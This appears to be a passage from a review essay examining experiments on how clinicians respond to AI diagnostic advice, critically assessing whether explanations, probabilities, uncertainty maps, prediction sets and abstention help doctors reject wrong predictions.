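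When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they can check it against what they already know. This may be true, but the physicians' accuracy on these cases was already so low that it could hardly fall. A physician whose first diagnosis was wrong could switch to the classifier's wrong diagnosis without lowering her score.

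A rough calculation shows how little evidence there is. The 153 physicians saw about 2.5 wrong predictions each, or about 380 in total. If they would have diagnosed about 11.5% of these images correctly without help, the wrong predictions could have changed only about 44 correct diagnoses, or 11 for each display. About half of the physicians saw the classifier's answer before giving their own, so there is no record of what they would have decided without it. That leaves perhaps 20 cases in which a switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one could have been observed.

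The lay participants' accuracy started at 69.7%, so it could fall much further than the physicians'. They also had only two answers to choose from, so accepting a wrong prediction meant giving up the right answer. A physician could add the classifier's suggestion to her list and still keep her own diagnosis first.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger proportion of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the classifier was wrong. The students may have deferred more, or they may just have known less about skin disease. Someone who ignored the classifier and was right about 11.5% of images would still get two such images wrong, and so count as deferential, 78% of the time (0.885²).

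The same problem affects another prominent finding, that the most deferential people were the least accurate without help. Lay participants classed as deferential were 65.8% accurate without help, compared with 72.5% for the others. Less skilled people are more likely to miss both of the images that the classifier gets wrong, so some of this difference would appear even if everyone ignored the classifier.

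One apparent benefit of written reasons was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without help). The improvement held when the classifier was wrong. Doctors whose confidence matches their accuracy can ask a colleague or order a test when they are likely to be wrong. The experiment gave the physicians only a photograph, so it couldn't show whether they would have done so.

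### Seeing the system's answer first

About half of each group gave their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. The others saw the classifier's diagnosis first, then reconsidered each image with it hidden. Xu and colleagues report that seeing the classifier's diagnosis first led to worse results when it was wrong, and call this "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to commit to their own diagnosis first.

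The evidence that people defer more when they see the model's answer first is weak. For both lay people and physicians, final accuracy across all images was about the same whether or not they saw the answer first. The proportion of lay people classed as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the answer first, but this difference was not significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that received written reasons. Each combination of display and order had about 19 physicians, so this increase amounts to three or four people.

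There are also reasons to show the answer early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, all the dermatologists committed to an answer before seeing the advice. They kept most of their correct judgements, but when their first answer was wrong, they adopted only 10% of the correct advice. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the order may not be why they adopted so little.

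A hospital might reasonably ask clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the classifier's prediction when a missed disease would be serious and the clinician has information that the classifier lacks. B's doctor would decide whether to refer B before learning that the system had raised no alert. The hospital would also have a record of disagreements, from which it could calculate both reliance rates once the diagnoses are known. Asking for the clinician's judgement first would be less useful where the classifier is much more accurate than the clinicians, because they would reject a lot of good advice.

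### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Specialists have more knowledge to check a written explanation against. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone. The others received text from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each.

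Radiologists who received step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped the radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their more detailed results don't support this very well. The ranges in the table cover both cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones.

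| | Little or no explanation | Step-by-step reasons | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis (first on the list) was right | 15 of 20 cases | 16 of 20 cases | 13 of 20 cases |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with step-by-step reasons as when it came with little or no explanation. The step-by-step format appears to prevent over-reliance only when compared with the list of five. Its advantage over the short format came from cases that GPT-4 got right, partly because GPT-4 got one more case right in the step-by-step format. One extra right answer in 20 could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points.

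Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the others. But when they compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasons, 90% with the short format and 96% with the list. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference.

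When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the radiologists agreed with it in 94.0% of cases with faulty step-by-step reasons and in 90.8% of cases with sound ones. Agreeing was harmless in these cases, but it suggests that the radiologists mostly judged the conclusion, since faulty reasons should have made them hesitate if they had checked the reasoning. None of the wrong diagnoses came with sound step-by-step reasons, so the experiment couldn't test that combination.

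The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, and some who agreed with a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake alone. GPT-4 was also wrong about different cases in the three formats, and about only four in the step-by-step format.

The result for the list of five is the most surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. In one example, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and tumours in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4 left melanoma out of its list, which began with metastatic carcinoma, but identified it in its step-by-step answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. A developer who shows doctors a prediction set should expect the same problem when the set omits the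 true diagnosis.

### Expertise and difficult cases

Expertise doesn't seem to have a consistent effect. In the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists trusted the advice less, so they tended to adopt correct advice less often and keep their own correct judgements more often. They were less willing to follow advice, but not necessarily better at judging when to follow it. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than example images did if the program's stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians more if it was high. The step-by-step reasons worked about equally well for more and less experienced radiologists.

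The difficulty of the case may matter more than the type of explanation. In the chest X-ray experiment, some physicians received wrong advice with an example image. Those told that a pneumonia in the upper right lung was congestion still gave the right diagnosis in 14 of 24 readings. Those told that a broken rib was a lung nodule did so in only 2 of 31. Even with correct advice, fewer than half of the physicians who saw an example image identified the broken rib. These differences between cases are much larger than the 2.5-point difference between boxes and examples.

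A doctor who can see the right answer herself can reject wrong advice with or without an explanation. She needs more help in an ambiguous case, but an explanation of a wrong prediction can also be more convincing there, because some of the evidence does support the prediction. This may have happened in the small expert study of egRUE.

Clinicians and classifiers also often make mistakes on different cases. Xu and colleagues found that their classifier tended to do better than people when the signs of a disease were subtle, and worse when a case was atypical or the image contained something unexpected. This is a reason to tell clinicians which kinds of case the classifier often gets wrong, since they may recognise an atypical patient even when they can't judge the explanation of that patient's score.

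### Whether per-case explanations offer false hope

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that doctors should not expect per-case explanations to tell them whether to trust a prediction. An explanation of a complicated model is usually an approximation, which may be poor for a particular patient. Even an accurate explanation has to be interpreted. A heat map may mark the right part of an X-ray without showing what the model detected there, and the doctor then assumes it was what she would have noticed herself. The paper recommends relying on thorough testing of the model in different hospitals and patient groups, much as doctors rely on trials of drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. It accepts that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

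One reply is that testing and explanation serve different purposes. Testing can establish that a classifier is right about 90% of a hospital's patients, but a doctor still has to decide whether a particular patient is one of the other 10%. Another reply is that Ghassemi and colleagues were writing about the methods of 2021, and better explanations might succeed where heat maps fail. Spitzer and colleagues make a similar claim for explanations that give step-by-step reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that an explanation becomes useful when it shows the evidence, uncertainty and limits of a prediction, and helps the reader decide whether to accept or question that prediction.

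The experiments mostly support the sceptics. Heat maps did not reliably protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. Every kind of explanation given to the lay participants made wrong predictions at least slightly more harmful. Step-by-step reasons improved radiologists' accuracy, but apparently not by helping them reject wrong diagnoses. Ghassemi co-wrote the study by Xu and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent test of her argument, but the hospital and radiology experiments are also consistent with it.

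A more basic reason to expect this is that a woman with the same results but a benign mass would get the same explanation as B, so no improvement in the explanation could reveal B's cancer.

The sceptics' case is weaker for errors that a doctor can check against something outside the model, such as a wrongly recorded HE4 result or a missing test. None of these experiments focused on such errors. Their participants saw wrong diagnoses, often with explanations that made them look reasonable, and had little independent information to check them against.

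It is therefore too early to conclude that per-case explanations are useless to clinicians. A better test would include several known causes of error, such as a wrongly entered result, a biased model and a disease that can't be detected from the inputs, and would report the two reliance rates for each. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for prospective studies that compare predictions shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and the prediction's uncertainty.

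## Whether showing uncertainty helps clinicians

In experiments, explanations mostly made people more willing to follow a classifier, whether it was right or wrong. Displaying uncertainty is supposed to help doctors see which predictions are doubtful, so they can check those and accept the rest as before. Kompa, Snoek and Beam argued for such displays in *Second opinion needed* (2021). Khanna, Wang and colleagues cite them in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025) for the idea that stating a model's confidence helps people recognise when its advice may be unreliable.

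Showing uncertainty can help a clinician only if the uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones and she understands the display. She also needs information that isn't in the model's input, such as the result of an ultrasound scan, or she will have nothing better to replace the doubtful prediction with.

The ovarian-mass scores meet the first condition fairly well. The earlier example had 500 women, 100 with the same values as each of the five patients. If the women with D's and E's values were marked as uncertain, that group would include 89 of the classifier's 117 errors.

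### One answer, or two with probabilities

Khanna and colleagues tested whether probabilities protect people from wrong advice. They gave 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each from a bank of exam questions. To choose the right medication in each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five options, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again, which gave 3,855 decisions in total. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank, and the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help, so they had something to gain from its advice.

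About half the students saw a single recommendation. The others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% atorvastatin and 30% fenofibrate for a man with abnormal blood fats and a previous heart attack. Half of each group also received GPT-4o's written reasons. The table shows average accuracy, which Khanna and colleagues define as the share of the 100 points that a student finally gave to the correct medication.

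| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two answers with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Single answer with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two answers with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Across both formats, explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. The advice was right in 73% of cases, so the average rose by 3.3 points.

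Splitting the results by the students' first answers approximates the two reliance rates, though the figures are average shares of points rather than counts of decisions. When students were wrong at first and the advice was right, they ended with 74.6% of their points on the correct medication without an explanation and 88.4% with one. When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept 35.7% on the correct medication without an explanation and 21.3% with one. The share with an explanation was thus 13.8 percentage points higher in the first case and 14.4 lower in the second. These similar differences suggest that the explanations made students follow GPT-4o more without making them better at judging when to follow it.

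Probabilities without an explanation had the opposite effect. Compared with a single answer, they lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the advice was right and raised it by 7.8 when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Some of this apparently healthy caution may come from the scoring. A student who copied "70% atorvastatin, 30% fenofibrate" would get 70 points instead of 100 if atorvastatin was correct, although she would prescribe the same drug. If fenofibrate was correct, she would get 30 points instead of none without having questioned the advice. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as equally informative in their theory, but in the experiment the probabilities gave students extra information by including a second answer.

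They also claim that probabilities make explanations more dangerous. When the advice was wrong, an explanation lowered performance by 6.6 points in the group shown probabilities and by 3.1 in the group shown single answers. They suggest that a persuasive explanation removes the doubt that the probabilities had raised.

That may happen, but the evidence is weak. Based on the published standard errors, the 3.5-point difference has a 95% interval of about −3 to +10, so it could be due to chance. The students who saw probabilities also had more room to decline, because they started at 18.2% rather than 10.4%. Even with an explanation, they did better after wrong advice than students who saw a single answer with an explanation. A more cautious conclusion is that adding an explanation can remove much of the protection that probabilities give.

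The participants in Khanna and colleagues' study were students answering exam questions about medication, although the researchers often call them physicians and their choices diagnoses. Each question had one correct answer, and the students could not order a test or consult a colleague. A warning of uncertainty might be more useful to a doctor who can do either.

### Explaining only the confident advice

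Explaining only the advice the model is confident about could keep the benefit of explanations and avoid some of the harm. Khanna and colleagues estimate that this policy would raise accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything. They calculated the figure from the existing data and did not try the policy on anyone.

Their own numbers give reason to doubt it. GPT-4o's confident advice made up 52% of cases and was right 74.4% of the time, so the rest must have been right about 72% of the time. A doctor would therefore learn almost nothing from GPT-4o's confidence about whether its advice was right.

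The 4.4-point gain also appears to be an average over explained cases only. If the other 48% of cases gained nothing, the average over all cases would be about 2.3 points, less than the gain from explaining everything. Khanna and colleagues still multiply the 4.4 points by all 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year to value the policy at $2.42 billion.

### Uncertainty maps for spinal tuberculosis

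Developers can also draw uncertainty onto a scan. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained a network to outline diseased tissue on MRI scans by classifying each pixel as diseased or not. They ran the network many times with random parts switched off, then coloured the pixels whose combined result was least certain. The map was informative, since 2.1% of pixels were wrong in the third of cases with the lowest average uncertainty, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest.

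Nine physicians each judged 30 outlines, 15 with the map and 15 without it. With the map, their average trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Duan and colleagues count both changes as benefits.

Neither shows appropriate reliance, which would require trust to rise for good outlines and fall for bad ones. Duan and colleagues selected ten outlines each of high, medium and low quality, so they could have compared trust across the three groups, but they report it only as an overall average and by the physicians' seniority. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher with the map (3.7 instead of 3.4), although the map doesn't change the outline and the two sets of cases were similar. The map may just have made the software look more competent.

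The shorter review time is equally hard to interpret. The physicians may have found errors faster because the map showed them where to look, or they may have stopped checking areas that looked certain. Skipping those areas would be risky because about one in ten cases that the map classed as reliable had a poor outline. The physicians rated the outlines but did not correct them, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

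The map flagged the faulty area in four of five obvious failures. This doesn't measure what the physicians noticed, and with only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Trust rose most among the three junior doctors, from 2.8 to 3.7. Duan and colleagues call this the greatest benefit, but it could also mean that the least experienced readers became the most willing to accept a bad outline.

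### Confidence scores

An experiment with breast ultrasound images illustrates what can go wrong with a simple confidence score. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without the classifier, then four more sets of ten with its results, which were 81% accurate. The result appeared on its own in the first of these sets, with probabilities in the second, with the tumour's location in the third, and with areas of high and low confidence marked in the fourth.

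Low confidence scores reduced the clinicians' trust and agreement and made them take longer, as supporters of these displays would hope. High scores increased trust but also led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Showing scores can therefore protect clinicians from the classifier's low-confidence errors while making its high-confidence errors more harmful.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have influenced the results. Images with low confidence scores were probably also harder to read, which would slow clinicians down whatever the screen showed. When clinicians had the classifier's help, they gave their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the classifier, so there is no record of how often they abandoned a correct judgement. Rezaeian and colleagues also mention that confidence scores and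 other additions did not improve trust in an earlier study they ran.

Explaining the uncertainty may add little to stating it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and their reported reliance on the system was about the same in all three conditions. Participants were significantly more confident when the system's stated certainty was high. Clinicians might respond differently, but the result does not support the idea that explaining uncertainty changes behaviour more than giving a number.

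Clinicians can also give a probability too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and overlooked the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a radiologist and a program both base their findings on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. A radiologist who makes both mistakes might ignore the program when it has more information than she does and feel too reassured when its prediction matches hers.

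Doctors look for other signs of reliability too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The two reliance rates depended heavily on whether the answer came with a citation that supported it:

| | Right advice adopted | Right judgements kept |
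|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

The physicians apparently treated a citation as evidence that the answer was right, and its absence as a reason for doubt. This helped when the model was right, but when the model was wrong and gave a citation, they abandoned about two-thirds of their correct answers. A displayed confidence score is likely to compete with cues like citations, so a low score next to a well-referenced answer may have little effect.

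### Prediction sets compared with probabilities

A prediction set gives the doctor a list of possible diagnoses instead of a probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* using decision theory, a way of working out what someone should do from the probability of each outcome and the harm or benefit it would bring. They point out that a doctor can use a calibrated probability directly to make a decision. A prediction set doesn't show how credible each of its diagnoses is, so the doctor needs a further rule for choosing among them.

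The difference matters most when the doctor has evidence of her own. Suppose an ultrasound scan shows an irregular mass, and among women with the same blood results this finding is five times as common in cancer as in benign masses. She can multiply the odds of cancer by five, which raises B's risk from 0.18 to 0.53 and C's from 0.05 to 0.20. With a referral threshold of 0.30, she would refer B but not C. If the screen showed only prediction sets with a single cut-off for both diagnoses, B and C would both get the set "benign", and she couldn't tell that the scan should change her decision for B but not for C.

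Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that prediction sets are the best aid for someone who wants the worst possible outcome to be as good as it can be. For D and E, whose sets contain both diagnoses, the worst outcome is a missed cancer, so a doctor who followed this rule would refer both. Under the clinic's threshold, E's risk of 0.27 is too low for referral to the surgeon. The worst-case rule would also treat a woman with a risk of 0.27 exactly like one with a risk of 0.70, which few clinicians would want if they knew the risks.

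The comparison is less one-sided in practice because many classifiers don't produce calibrated probabilities. A neural network's outputs may add up to 1 without matching observed frequencies, and correcting them for many diagnoses and patient groups takes a lot of data. A set can also direct a busy doctor's attention to a few possibilities she might have overlooked. Where the probabilities are good enough, the screen could show each diagnosis in the set with its probability.

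*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports a possible benefit for cancer classification. In 79.7% of the misclassified samples, which the study calls "rescued", the prediction set still contained the correct label. For one breast cancer, the set listed three possible subtypes and showed that the tumour's HER2 status was uncertain. HER2 status affects treatment, and a further laboratory test could settle it. A pathologist still has to order the test or choose the right label, and in the other 20.3% of misclassified samples the set did not contain the correct label.

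Only an experiment with clinicians could show whether such lists improve decisions. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025), which describes prediction sets for checking tube positions, recommends randomised trials comparing radiologists' accuracy and decision time with and without the system. Such a trial should also check what the radiologists think the coverage rate means. Kladny and colleagues worry that the usual guarantee could encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

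Hullman and colleagues also object that most of these experiments judge a decision only by how it turned out. A doctor who doesn't refer B is following the clinic's own rule, since 0.18 is below 0.30, but an experiment would count her decision as wrong if B had cancer. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a needless referral the same weight. If a display led doctors to order a scan for all 100 women with B's values, the scans might find 18 cancers, but a study that measured accuracy would record 82 mistakes. Researchers should decide in advance how much each kind of mistake matters and score decisions accordingly.

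### When the system gives no answer

Some clinicians would like software to indicate when it can't judge a case. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians at a Belgian hospital for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), and one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

Abstention removes the risk of over-reliance for the cases it covers, because the doctor has no advice to follow, but it also withholds correct advice. If the ovarian-mass system abstained for the 200 women with D's and E's values, it would withhold 111 correct results along with 89 wrong ones. Doctors would have to classify more than 111 of these women correctly to make fewer mistakes than the classifier.

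The studies of COMPOSER and CoDoC do not settle this comparison. A trial would need to measure doctors' accuracy on the cases the system declined to decide, and whether they became less careful with the results it did give. A doctor who knows that the software abstains when in doubt may take every other result as certain.

A developer can apply the same restraint to claims about the system as a whole. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method for testing whether there is enough evidence to promise a limit on severe errors. The method could certify an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and skin lesions, but it could not certify a 1% limit in any of the three imaging settings because there were too few severe cases. Certifying even one 1% limit with 95% confidence would require about 299 severe cases with no errors (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05), and testing several claims at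 once would require more. A clinician who reads "error rate below 1%" on a screen has good reason to ask how many severe cases the developers tested.

### What the clinician has to do with each format

The formats leave different parts of the decision to the clinician. The table shows what the screen could display for D, who had a false alarm, and for B, whose cancer the classifier missed.

| Format | D's screen | B's screen | What the doctor has to do |
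|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 38% | 18% | Combine it with her own findings and the harm of each mistake |
| Verbal category | high risk | low risk | Accept cut-offs that someone else chose |
| Prediction set | cancer, benign | benign | Choose within the set and consider what it leaves out |
| Named source of doubt | CA125 conflicts with HE4 and age | no conflict found | Check that the doubt is real and find a test that could settle it |
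| No answer | no result | no alert | Decide without advice |

A numeric score takes the most skill to use but discards the least information. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of decisions about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, moderate risk scores helped clinicians decide what information to gather next. They often gave a small amount of fluid to see how the patient responded, since, as one said, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". They rarely accepted AI information that contradicted their first assessment.

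A verbal category is quicker to read, but it hides differences within the category. If "low risk" means any score below the alert threshold, it covers C at 0.05, B at 0.18 and E at 0.27. A doctor looking at a suspicious ultrasound scan would need to know the actual score.

Clinicians can act on a warning of uncertainty most easily when it correctly names the source of the doubt. However, ConfiDx usually misidentified the missing evidence, and plausible explanations sometimes misled the experts who tested egRUE. Developers should probably limit the sources these warnings name to facts that a program can check, such as a missing test or an old result.

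Clinicians' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between display formats. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 general practitioners the same kind of diagnostic advice with explanations laid out as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The layout affected how long the doctors took, how much mental effort they reported and how much they trusted the system, but had no significant effect on their accuracy. They were right in over 95% of cases even when the system was less reliable, so there was little room for any layout to improve accuracy. The study tested explanations rather than uncertainty displays, but a hospital that asked doctors which uncertainty display they trusted most could similarly choose one that doesn't make them more accurate.

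None of the formats can warn a doctor about an error the classifier makes with confidence. Among the 500 women, marking those with D's or E's values as uncertain would cover 62 of the 67 false alarms (93%) but only 27 of the 50 missed cancers (54%). The other 23 missed cancers would be among women like B and C, whose doctors would see neither conflicting diagnoses nor an abstention. B's risk score might still prompt a scan, but a woman with C's values has a risk of only 5 in 100, so her doctor would need some other reason to investigate further.
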